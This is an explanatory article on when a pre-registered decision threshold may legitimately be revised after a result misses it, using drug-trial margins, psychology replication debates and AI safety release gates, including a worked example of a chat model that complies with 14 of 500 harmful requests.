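# When revising a pre-registered threshold after a blocked result is legitimate

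## What is a pre-registered threshold, and when does it block a result?

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and decision rules in a dated document, and preserving it, before anyone sees the results. It began in medicine, spread to psychology, and has lately reached research on artificial intelligence. The document often sets a threshold, which is a number or described condition that determines what the result will permit. A drug company might agree to call its trial a success only if the p-value falls below 0.05. An AI developer might agree to release a model only if it fails less than a certain share of safety tests. Sometimes a result misses the threshold, and the people who set it then find reasons to think they chose it badly. Statisticians, drug regulators and AI developers have all had to consider whether the threshold may still be changed at that point.

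According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers who preregister a study specify the design and analysis plan and post the plan where others can find it before they observe the outcomes, then report every analysis they planned. The reporting requirement matters most here because it means a team must publish the threshold it missed along with the ones it met.

### From drug trials to language models

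In 1997 a US law required the National Institutes of Health to set up a public register of trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000, according to the site's timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. The National Library of Medicine's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000) reports that it held more than 4,000 studies by that April. Its first purpose was to inform patients and the public about trials. Registration remained largely voluntary until medical journals began to require it. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, a 2004 statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, 11 journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if it was on a public register by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. The editors wanted to stop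 sponsors from hiding trials that made their products look bad, so they required each entry to state the hypothesis and define the primary and secondary outcomes. Their minimum list did not include an analysis plan or the number that would count as success.

Psychologists filled that gap about a decade later, after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes how the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated published psychology studies in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Much of the suspicion fell on flexible analysis, in which researchers drop some participants or switch outcomes until a result is significant. A registered analysis plan, with its decision rule, removes much of that freedom.

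Estimates of how common pre-registration is in psychology vary with the work sampled. Simonsohn (2023), in *Preregistration Prevalence*, found at least one pre-registered study in 43% of the 2022 papers in four leading journals that publish psychology experiments. Ten years earlier, the practice was virtually unknown there. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* reports 7% for a random sample of 2022 articles from the whole field, and 14% for prominent journals. That survey counted only pre-registrations that readers could open immediately, and it included many kinds of empirical work besides experiments. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

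Pre-registration reached machine learning later still. In 2021 van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, in *Preregistering NLP research*, noted that researchers on language processing rarely discussed it. A pilot workshop had just run at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Its proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that a culture of beating the best existing score leads researchers to leave out their negative results. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI research venues still did not require pre-registration, and Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

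Vaccaro quotes economists who see little point in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but replies that the low price makes selective reporting worse, since anyone can try hundreds of set-ups and publish one. In a simulation of 2,430 ways to run the same experiment on language models, the measured bias ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In a sign that practice is changing, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, includes a check for a publicly verifiable plan that predates the evaluation.

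### What can change, and what to call it

Gringras measured how safely six AI models behaved when wrapped in scaffolds, software that breaks up a model's task or adds steps to it. Gringras registered beforehand that an average difference within 2 percentage points, up or down, would count as no difference. Two scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points and met that standard. A third lowered it by 7.3 points, so Gringras could not call it harmless.

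Any threshold will sometimes pass something it should fail, and the chance of this is called the false-pass rate. In a significance test, passing means declaring that an effect exists, so the false-pass rate is the Type I error rate, which researchers usually set at 5% by convention.

"Changing the plan" can mean any of three things. One is an amendment, which is a recorded change to the registered plan itself. The international standard for clinical trials, as reproduced in ACRP's *Protocol Amendment*, defines it similarly as "a documented description of a change(s) to a protocol". Gringras filed one on discovering that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) did not test any safety property. The addendum introduced a proper sycophancy test and kept the old questions in the study as a comparison.

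A deviation is a difference between what people did and what the plan specified, whether or not anyone amended the plan. The FDA, the US drug regulator, acknowledges that its regulations do not define the term. Its December 2024 draft guidance, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Clinical Trial Protocol Deviations* (2025), defines it broadly as "any change, divergence, or departure" from the design or procedures in the protocol. Calling something a deviation does not imply misconduct. US government instructions on the website of HHS, the federal health department, use the term both for departures that an investigator clears in advance with the sponsor and an ethics board and for a patient's missed appointment.

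In a reinterpretation, someone reads a rule in a new way, without changing its text, so that it permits something it did not permit before. Suppose a rule limits "serious errors" without defining the phrase. After the results arrive, the team decides that an error a user could easily notice is not serious. A reader who compares the old and new versions of the document will find no difference.

A single study can have both amendments and deviations, as one at OpenAI did. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave after release. They took earlier users' conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and amended them on 20 April after making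 the simulation more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcome data until 21 April. The amendment didn't change the hypotheses or the statistical tests. The team later found two mistakes in the registered figures for the rival methods and corrected them in the analysis. These corrections were deviations because the team had already seen the outcomes.

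### Three kinds of block

A result is blocked when the registered rule forbids a claim, a release or the next step because of it. Which of these the rule forbids greatly affects who is harmed by the block and who is harmed if someone lifts it wrongly.

In the most common case, a hypothesis test fails and the researchers can't make the claim they had planned. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would forecast misbehaviour better than simply assuming that each kind would stay as frequent as it was under the previous model. Across 20 categories the p-value was 0.66, which gave the prediction no support. A result can also meet the threshold and still not justify the planned claim. Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts, and here the p-value was 0.047, under the usual threshold of 0.05.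 Yet they write that this result "should not be described as confirmatory", because they had corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The corrections had made their own method's results worse, since the two p-values were 0.20 and 0.006 beforehand.

A quality check blocks an earlier step, the analysis itself. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a small language model that appeared to hold information about cause and effect without using it. Xun wanted to know what fraction of a certain shift in the model's answers an intervention could restore. That fraction is meaningless when the shift, its denominator, is close to zero. Xun therefore registered that at least 25 of 50 test cases had to show a shift large enough to measure. Only 11 did. The registered plan specified what to do in this case, and Xun followed it by switching to a different design. A block of this kind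 provides little evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, because the instrument could not test it.

The third kind of block applies to an action. When a result crosses a safety limit, the developer may not release the model, or must first meet some burdensome requirement. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide on deployment. Some of the largest developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie stronger safeguards to set levels of dangerous ability in a model. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the tradeoff in any such gate between holding back some safe systems and releasing some risky ones. A developer who wrongly lifts a block exposes users and bystanders to risk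 from the day of release, whereas a psychologist who does so adds a false finding to the literature, which others may later fail to replicate.

Safety limits also reverse the usual meaning of a score. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so the developer passes when the model scores low. A developer whose model is too capable would therefore gain from raising the threshold, whereas a researcher whose effect is too small would gain from lowering it.

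### Fourteen out of 500

In a hypothetical case, a team wants to release a chat model it has built. Before testing, the team registers a rule that it may release the model only if the model complies with at most 2% of 500 harmful requests, or 10 requests. The model complies with 14, or 2.8%, so the rule blocks the release.

The rule can pass a model whose true compliance rate is above the limit. If each request is an independent trial with the same chance of compliance, a model with a true rate of 4%, twice the limit, will comply with 10 or fewer requests and pass about 1 time in 100. A model with a true rate of 3% will pass about 11 times in 100.

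Four members of the team each propose a revision.

- (A) One has re-read the 14 answers and reports that 5 of them were really refusals, which the grader had marked wrongly. That leaves 9.
- (B) Another argues that the limit should be 3%, because 2% was only a round number and nobody had a particular reason for it.
- (C) A third says that the team calculated the limit from a harm budget, a cap on the total harm it would tolerate from the model in use. Someone entered one input wrongly, and the corrected calculation gives 3%.
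- (D) The last wants to drop a group of requests as "ambiguous", since a reasonable person might not call them harmful.

Proposals B and C both raise the threshold to 3%, which allows 15 failures in 500 requests, so the model would pass with 14. Under either proposal, a model with a true failure rate of 4% would pass about 15 times in 100 instead of once. The proposals differ only in their reasons, which conflict over whether the 2% came from a calculation. Proposal D keeps the 2% but removes some requests from the test. If the 2% applies to the remaining requests, the model could pass only if at least 5 of its 14 failures were among those removed.

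All four proposals were made after the model was found to have complied with 14 requests. If it had complied with 8, probably no one would have re-read the answers or checked the inputs to the harm budget.

Researchers who pre-register disagree about how to treat such proposals. The simplest policy is in Xun's protocol, where thresholds are "never lowered" once data exist. This prevents the team from weakening its own test after seeing the data, but it would also hold the team to a typing error in the registered number as firmly as to a considered judgement. Vaccaro accepts departures from a plan if researchers disclose and justify them, which would let the team correct the typing error but leaves open what counts as a justification. B, C and D each come with a justification. The question is which of the four revisions, if any, the team may adopt now that it knows the result, and what it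 would have to show the people who relied on the 2%.

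## Why does moving a threshold after seeing the result weaken a test?

How strict a test is depends on what the team would do after every possible result, including the ones it did not get. Suppose the team whose model failed on 14 of 500 requests adopts revision B and raises its limit from 10 failures to 15, and that it would have done the same after 11, 12, 13 or 15 failures. It would then release the model after 15 or fewer failures and hold it back after 16 or more, just as if it had registered a limit of 15. The registered limit of 10 has no effect on what the team does, so its real limit was 15 all along. That would be true even if the model had failed only 8 times and nobody had proposed a revision.

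### The false-pass rate of a movable threshold

The cost is easiest to calculate for a significance test. Researchers compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. When there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so 5% fall below 0.05 and another 5% fall between 0.05 and 0.10. Researchers who keep to a threshold of 0.05 will therefore declare a false effect 5% of the time. Now suppose that whenever the p-value lands between 0.05 and 0.10 they move the threshold to 0.10 with probability q. They add false declarations at a rate of 0.05 × q, which gives

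false-pass rate = 0.05 + 0.05q.

If the team would move the threshold half the time, the false positive rate is 7.5%. If they would always move it, the rate is 10%, even though they present the test as a 5% test. Readers can rarely learn how likely a team is to move its threshold. When they see a team do it once, they know only that the probability is not zero.

Researchers can loosen a test in the same way without changing the 0.05 threshold. A two-sided test can detect an effect in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect one only in the direction the researchers predicted. If a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08, switching to a one-sided test in the direction of the observed effect halves it to 0.04. A researcher who would make this switch whichever way the data went also has a false-pass rate of 10%.

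For revision B, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a model passes under each limit, if the 500 requests are independent.

| True failure rate | Passes "at most 10" | Passes "at most 15" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 95% |
| 3% | 11% | 57% |
| 4% | 1% | 15% |

If a team would loosen the limit with probability q after seeing 11 to 15 failures, a 3% model passes with a probability of about 0.115 + 0.453q. The extra passes might not be errors if a 3% model ought to pass, as someone who favours revision B may argue, but the team would need a reason to accept 3% other than having just scored 2.8%. That argument also doesn't cover 4% models, which even revision B is supposed to stop.

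The table makes revision B look better than it is, because it assumes that the team would not have raised the limit past 3%. If the model had failed 17 times, or 3.4%, someone could have argued for 4%, which is also a round number. A limit of 4% allows 20 failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass 92% of the time.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) describe the general form of this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, such as which participants to exclude and which comparison to make. Researchers who pre-register fix φ in advance, while those who go fishing try many values of φ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead look at the data and run a single sensible analysis, but would have chosen a different sensible one if the data had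 looked different. Their choices then depend on the data, written φ(y), and the p-value no longer means what it appears to mean.

The problem comes from the definition of a p-value, which depends on results that could have occurred but didn't. To calculate how often a procedure would give a significant result across those other data sets, we need to know what the researcher would have done with them. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore says that even a full list of the analyses a team conducted is not enough. Researchers accused of fishing usually reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken believe them but think this reply does not answer the criticism.

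One of Gelman and Loken's cases is close to revision D, the proposal to drop some "ambiguous" requests. Petersen and colleagues had reported a stronger link between men's arm size and their opposition to redistributing wealth among men of high social status. With the questions from their Danish study, the American data showed no significant result. Two of those questions proved unreliable among Americans, and when the researchers removed them, the result became significant. Gelman and Loken allow that removing the questions may make perfect sense, but the decision depended on the data.

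*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) compares two studies from the same journal and year. One reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and the other reported that ovulation changed how women planned to vote. The two teams counted different days as fertile and had different rules for excluding participants. Each team got a significant result using choices it had not preregistered.

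Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to test how much such choices can matter. They drew groups of 20 simulated participants from the same distribution, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They gave an imaginary researcher up to four kinds of freedom and counted how often at least one permitted analysis came out significant. Each reported rate comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

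| Freedom | p < 0.10 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures, or average them | 17.8% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 14.5% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 21.6% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or not | 23.2% | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| All four | 81.5% | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 can at most double the false-pass rate of an otherwise fixed test. Using all four freedoms multiplies that rate by twelve at the original threshold. A researcher who uses all of them with a threshold of 0.01 has a higher false-pass rate than one who sets 0.10 and uses none. So the team in the example would gain little by keeping its 2% threshold if it could still re-grade answers (revision A) or drop requests (revision D) until the model passed.

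These simulations model fishing, because the simulated researcher succeeds if any analysis works. The figures are an upper limit for someone who looks at the data and then runs a single test. That person comes closer to the limit the better they can predict from the data which test will succeed.

Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another piece of music and adjusted the results for the age of each student's father. The analysis showed that the Beatles song had made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

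### Severity, and when a late hypothesis is well tested

None of this proves that the order of events matters in itself, since people often get a hypothesis from the data and have excellent evidence for it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo accounts for this by saying that a claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In a properly designed significance test, the severity with which researchers may infer an effect is 1 minus the p-value. Registering a plan helps to keep severity high and lets others check it, but a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can also pass a severe test.

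Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of police who have no suspect until they search a whole DNA database and find a match. The match is still good evidence if false matches are extremely rare. Mayo also describes how, after someone dented her 1976 Camaro, she looked for a type of car whose tail fin fitted the dent. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, but the test was still good because hardly anything but that type of fin could have left a dent of that shape.

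In the DNA case, how much harm searching does depends on how rare false matches are. If the test wrongly matches an innocent person one time in a billion, about one in a thousand searches through a million innocent people will turn up a false match. If the error rate is one in a million, about 63% of those searches will. A search does little harm if it would rarely succeed when there is no true answer to find.

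Revision B fails this standard. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would fail under the registered limit 89 times in 100, so the original test was a fairly severe one for the claim that the rate is below 3%. With a limit of 15, the same model would fail only 43 times in 100. Loosening a limit always makes a test less severe to some degree, because it can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse.

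Revision C, the corrected harm budget, differs because it includes a factual claim that someone can check. If the source document gives one number and the calculation uses another, the team has good evidence of a mistake, whatever prompted the check. But a team that searches for mistakes only after a failure will tend to stop when it finds one that helps, so it won't learn whether the calculation contains another mistake whose correction would lower the limit.

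### If only the likelihoods count

Many Bayesian statisticians, and others who accept the likelihood principle, deny that moving a threshold changes the strength of the evidence. They hold that data bear on a hypothesis only through its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Fourteen failures in 500 have a probability of 10.4% if the true rate is 3%, and 5.2% if it is 2%. The result therefore favours 3% over 2% by two to one, which is weak evidence, whether the team registered a limit of 10, a limit of 15 or no limit. What the researchers planned, or would have done with other data, does not enter the calculation.

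Defenders of this view apply it to optional stopping, where a researcher keeps collecting data until the result is significant. Mayo quotes the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who acknowledges that some people consider this cheating but says that mathematical analysis contradicts them. She replies that his analysis assumes a measure of evidence that doesn't account for error rates. Optional stopping doesn't change a Bayesian's verdict on a given set of data, but it raises the chance of reaching that verdict wrongly.

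For significance tests, at least, the chance of a false positive can rise a lot. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues had a researcher start with 10 participants per group and test again after adding each further participant per group, up to 50. The simulated researcher found a false effect 22% of the time. Richard Royall, a statistician who defends the likelihood view, concedes that the probability of misleading evidence matters when planning a study, but he holds that once the data are in, such probabilities "are not relevant for interpreting the results".

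This view gives less support for moving a threshold than it seems to. If the limit has no bearing on the evidence, raising it doesn't make the model look any safer. A Bayesian team would decide whether to release a model by weighing the harm of releasing it at each possible failure rate against the harm of holding it back, and its limit would follow from those harms. The team learns something about the model from the 14 failures, but nothing about how bad those harms would be.

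### Rubin's objections

Mark Rubin of Durham University has argued in a series of papers that most worries about inflated error rates are mistaken. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, imagines a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.061, removes one outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second figure. Mayo would say that the researcher had two chances to find an effect. With independent tests that gives a false-pass rate of 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. (These two tests share all but one participant, so the real figure would be much closer to 5%.)

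Rubin replies that the error rate applies to the inference the researcher reports. That inference concerns the data without outliers, and it had a 5% chance of being wrong if there was no effect. Rubin compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs, where picking out the one positive result does not make the test less accurate for that athlete.

The analogy fits a moved threshold badly, because the athletes are 20 different people and the team has one model, one set of results and two pass marks. Rubin has a more direct argument for moved thresholds. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) proposes conditioning on the analysis the researcher actually did, as though every repetition of the study would use it too. A researcher who ends up with a threshold of 0.10 then has a test with a 10% Type I error rate, and *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually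 Inflated* (Rubin, 2023) adds that nobody can call that rate inflated if the researcher explicitly set it at 10%. The 2020 paper accepts that registering an unusual threshold shows that the results did not influence it. But Rubin considers registration redundant when the researcher can justify the threshold convincingly, since a strong reason without registration should persuade readers more than a weak reason with it.

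The method in *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) also conditions on the path taken and lets researchers ignore the forking paths, but it compares the result only with data sets that would have produced the same answer to the analyst's earlier query. If the researcher moved the threshold to 0.10 because the p-value lay between 0.05 and 0.10, every data set in the comparison passes at 0.10 whether or not the effect is real, so passing the new threshold adds no evidence.

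In a familiar story, a Texan shoots at a barn, paints a target around a cluster of holes and claims to be a marksman. Rubin maintains that the chance of hitting a target of that size is still calculated correctly, but also accepts that painting the target afterwards invalidates the claim to skill. A developer's decision to release a model rests on a similar claim, that the model is safe enough to use. If the developer moved the threshold after seeing the result, a correctly calculated error rate is not enough to support that claim.

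Rubin's other objection accepts Mayo's reasoning and uses it to argue against pre-registration. Suppose researchers register Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, but would sensibly switch to Welch's t-test if they found that the variances differed. In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, Rubin (2025) points out that researchers who allow themselves such changes can't list in advance every change that future samples might call for. They therefore don't know how many tests their procedure contains and can't calculate its false-pass rate. This is true even if they followed their plan exactly, as long as they would have departed from it with different data. Forbidding all changes doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers would then use an unsuitable test on some samples. Rubin concludes that a registered plan that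 permits such changes reveals no more about severity than having no plan.

Daniel Lakens, a psychologist, defends pre-registration on Mayo's grounds and has set out when researchers may justifiably deviate from it. He thinks other researchers can still judge a test's severity after a deviation. According to Rubin, Lakens would have them consider which other analyses were defensible and what results those would have given. Rubin objects that this accounts only for the data the original researchers got and leaves out the changes they would have made with other samples.

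Lakens could give a stronger answer for thresholds, though. When limits apply to a single count, any model that passes with a limit of 10 failures also passes with a limit of 15. A team's false-pass rate therefore can't exceed the rate for the loosest limit it might have adopted. The team doesn't need to know how many forking paths there were, only how loose that limit could be, and it can settle this in advance by registering how far it may ever loosen the limit. Statisticians have also developed adaptive designs, which allow some changes during a study at a known error rate.

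Mayo could answer that she objects to searching through data because it does a poor job, in the case at hand, of telling real effects from spurious ones, not because the long-run rate is unknown. Switching to Welch's test because the groups have unequal variances need not have that fault. She and the statistician David Cox similarly allow a researcher to change the form of an analysis because the new form fits the data better, but not because it gives a smaller p-value. Rubin says that if the new analysis does both, Mayo would have to find out what the researcher intended. The same doubt about intent arises over any late revision that has a decent reason behind it and also lets the model pass. A blind revision would avoid this doubt, because people who cannot tell which way a change will move the result cannot choose it to make the model pass.

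### What each view implies for revision B

On Mayo's view, and on Gelman and Loken's, the team has to say how far it would have raised the limit on failures. If it can honestly say that it would never have accepted more than 15, its test had the error rates of a test with a limit of 15, and it should publish those rates. Otherwise, nobody knows how strict the test was, and a pass provides very little evidence.

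Someone who judges evidence only by likelihoods would have the team report 14 failures in 500 and leave the limit out of the evidence. The team could still change the limit, but only by showing that it had misjudged the harm of releasing or delaying the model.

Rubin would let the team adopt the new limit after the fact if it gave a convincing reason and stated the new limit's error rates. Revision B does not meet even this condition, because its objection to 2%, that it was only a round number, applies equally to 3%. Revision C could meet it if the corrected calculation holds up. The team could not say in either case that the model had passed the registered test.

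## How does a threshold derived from theory differ from a tuned tolerance?

Revisions B and C would both raise the team's limit from 2% to 3%, but they differ in how the original 2% was set. If the team calculated it, someone can redo the calculation to find out what the limit should have been, which isn't possible if the team picked 2% because it was a round number.

A derived threshold comes from a stated calculation based on a theory, a measured quantity or a limit on harm, so two people with the same inputs will get the same number. A tuned tolerance is a threshold that someone picked by judgement, convention or trial runs, and a somewhat different number would have worked as well. Most thresholds are partly derived and partly tuned.

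### From theorems to round numbers

Some thresholds in physics are derived purely from theory. In experiments on pairs of entangled particles, physicists combine four measured correlations into a quantity called S. A theorem shows that S cannot exceed 2 if each particle carries its responses with it and measuring one has no effect on the other. Laboratories cannot adjust that limit. But physicists still have to choose how far above 2 a measurement must lie before they rule out chance, because the theorem doesn't determine that margin.

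A limit calculated from noise also depends on a choice. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniel Lakens's online statistics textbook, considers a study with 50 people in each of two groups and a significance threshold of 0.05. The difference between the groups must reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant. That figure follows from the group size and the significance threshold, but the choice of 0.05 is a convention. A threshold of 0.01 would raise the figure to about 0.53.

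Other limits come from weighing costs against harm. The same chapter describes an analysis of mental training for drivers over 75. The training cost $247.50 per driver, the chance of an accident was 7.1%, and an accident cost $22,000. The analysts found that training every driver was worthwhile if it cut accidents by 25%. A reader who divides the cost of training by the expected cost of accidents gets only 16%, and can then ask what else the 25% depends on, perhaps the comparison the analysts also made with screening drivers first.

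Nobody can check a convention in this way. The chapter quotes one statistician who recommends intervals of 67%, 89% and 97% because they are prime numbers and easy to remember. A number set from trial runs has some connection to data, but often not to the outcome that matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that looked at how the best public models scored on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and then chose 50% accuracy as the score that would trigger a full programme of dangerous-capability evaluations. No calculation connects that score to a level of harm, and 45% would have served equally well.

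### How much worse may a new drug be?

Drug regulators have published detailed rules for setting a threshold that is part derived and part tuned. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, doctors usually can't ethically give patients a placebo. A trial may instead test whether the new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The non-inferiority margin is the shortfall the trial must rule out, and FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to set it in two steps.

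M1 is the whole benefit of the standard drug over a placebo. The new trial has no placebo group, so statisticians estimate M1 from past trials. They usually take the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the new drug might be worse than the standard one by M1, it might be no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of benefit that clinicians would accept, and it can't exceed M1.

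Reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, had to match an older drug, streptokinase. Past trials showed streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The cautious estimate was 2.1 points, which became M1. Clinicians decided a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

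For ximelagatran, a proposed alternative to the blood thinner warfarin, the calculation used ratios. In six past trials, warfarin cut the rate of strokes and similar events to 0.361 times the placebo rate, or 0.527 times on the cautious estimate. Going without warfarin therefore multiplied the risk by at least 1/0.527, or 1.898, which is M1. Keeping half of the effect on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root, so M2 was 1.378. In the ximelagatran trial, the estimated risk was 1.39 times the risk with warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. Since 2.12 is above both margins, the trial did not show that ximelagatran kept half of warfarin's effect, or even that it worked. Halving the extra risk directly, without logarithms, would have given an M2 of 1.449, so the margin depends on the choice of scale as well as the fraction.

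The FDA acknowledges that M2 is often half of M1 partly because keeping a larger share of the effect would require impractically large trials. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies objected to M2 as "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the 2010 draft, and that the final version did not redefine it. In comments on that draft, EFSPI (2025), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, asks the FDA to require only M1. Under that rule, reteplase would have had to rule out only a 2.1-point rise in deaths, which is almost the entire reduction that streptokinase achieved.

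The FDA is more lenient about M2 than about M1, the derived margin. Missing M1 is like getting a p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary trial, and the FDA would rarely accept it. But if a trial was meant to rule out a loss of more than 50% of the standard drug's benefit and could rule out only a loss of more than 52%, the FDA might accept the result. For reteplase, this would have meant a margin of 1.09 points instead of 1.05.

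This leniency is fairly safe because a drug that narrowly misses M2 may still be well inside M1, in which case the trial has shown that it works. The FDA also leaves the registered margin unchanged and judges how much the miss matters. It does not accept a margin that a company first sets after seeing the results. This argument doesn't justify Revision B, because nobody has calculated an outer limit for the chat model, and its 14 failures exceed the limit of 10 by 40%, while 52 exceeds 50 by only 4%.

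M1 itself can change late, but the FDA's main reason for changing it is that a badly run trial can make two drugs look alike when they aren't. The FDA may then reduce M1, which makes the test harder to pass. It may not know how large the reduction should be until the trial is over.

### The smallest effect worth finding

Psychologists set a similar threshold when they choose a smallest effect size of interest, the smallest effect that would matter in theory or practice. This threshold sometimes comes from theory. Burriss and colleagues tested the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile part of their cycle as a signal to men. A signal works only if the receiver can see it, so the threshold was the smallest change in redness that the naked eye can detect. The faces of 22 women did redden, but by less than that, and the hypothesis failed. To rescue it by lowering the threshold, someone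 would have to show that men can see smaller changes in redness than the threshold assumed.

In other cases, researchers take measurements but still have to judge which change is large enough to count. Anvari and Lakens had people complete a mood questionnaire twice and say whether their mood had changed. Among those who said "a little", scores had changed by an average of 0.26 points for positive mood and 0.28 for negative mood, which suggests a threshold of about 0.3. Basing the threshold on "a little" rather than "a lot" was a judgement.

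A formula can also contain a tuned number that is easy to miss. When a replication has no obvious threshold, Simonsohn proposes using the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a study of 20 people, that is 0.358 standard deviations. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends the method but says that 30% or 35% would be just as defensible.

The chapter also gives an example of moving such a threshold. Researchers want to show that a tiring task doesn't affect people's mood, and they decide that differences smaller than half a point don't matter. With 15 people per group, the difference is −0.32 points, with an interval from −0.99 to 0.35, so they can't rule out a difference of half a point. If they now decided that only a full point matters, the same data would pass, with a p-value of about 0.048. The chapter suggests collecting more data instead,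 which would tell the researchers something new about mood. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.14 and just fit inside the original half-point limit, also with a p-value of 0.048.

### A dollar figure and a simulated network

AI developers usually care about harm in the world but can only test what a model does in a laboratory. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for help with cyberattacks that has to connect laboratory results to real-world harm. They start from a threat model, an account of who might misuse an AI model and how. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

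They start from a figure of $500 billion for the harm cybercrime does each year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are their own estimates. They compare the extra annual harm with $1 billion, a figure from a California law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would cause, which implies that such access would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year.

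No one can measure this harm before a release, so a test stands in for it. Models try to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (pieces of text). Under the lowest proposed threshold, a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes the whole attack at a rate above zero. No model completed the attack before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was later credited with 6 of 10.

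The dollar calculation explains why the test matters, but it doesn't determine the cut-off. Anterola and colleagues say the cut-off "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised", so a developer who found a mistake in the $500 billion figure would have no grounds for changing the cut-off. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) ties tests to harm more closely. It matches each step of an attack to a relevant test, such as a coding test for writing malware, and uses the hardest task a model can do to estimate how much the model would help an attacker. A cut-off calculated this way would move if the harm estimate changed, though someone still has to judge which test fits which step.

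Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the outcome. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One completion in 10 attempts, for example, puts it at 0.25%. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. How strict the threshold is therefore depends largely on the number of attempts, which the threat model doesn't determine.

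### What can overturn each kind

Suppose the team's harm budget allows 600 harmful answers a month, and the team divides this by an expected 30,000 harmful requests to get a limit of 2%. The forecast it relied on was actually 20,000, but someone typed the wrong number. The correct limit is 600 divided by 20,000, or 3%. This is revision C, and the team cannot choose the new value. If the forecast had been 40,000, the same correction would have lowered the limit to 1.5%, and the team would have had to accept that too.

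A derived threshold can also become outdated. After the reteplase trial, the FDA recognised that heart attack deaths had been falling even among patients on placebo, so streptokinase could no longer be expected to save 2.1 patients in every 100. For later drugs of this type, the FDA used ratios, which seemed more stable. The tenecteplase trial had to show that the risk of death was less than 1.14 times the risk with the standard drug. The upper limit for that ratio was 1.104, and tenecteplase was approved. The FDA applied the new calculation to later trials and did not use it to reopen the reteplase trial.

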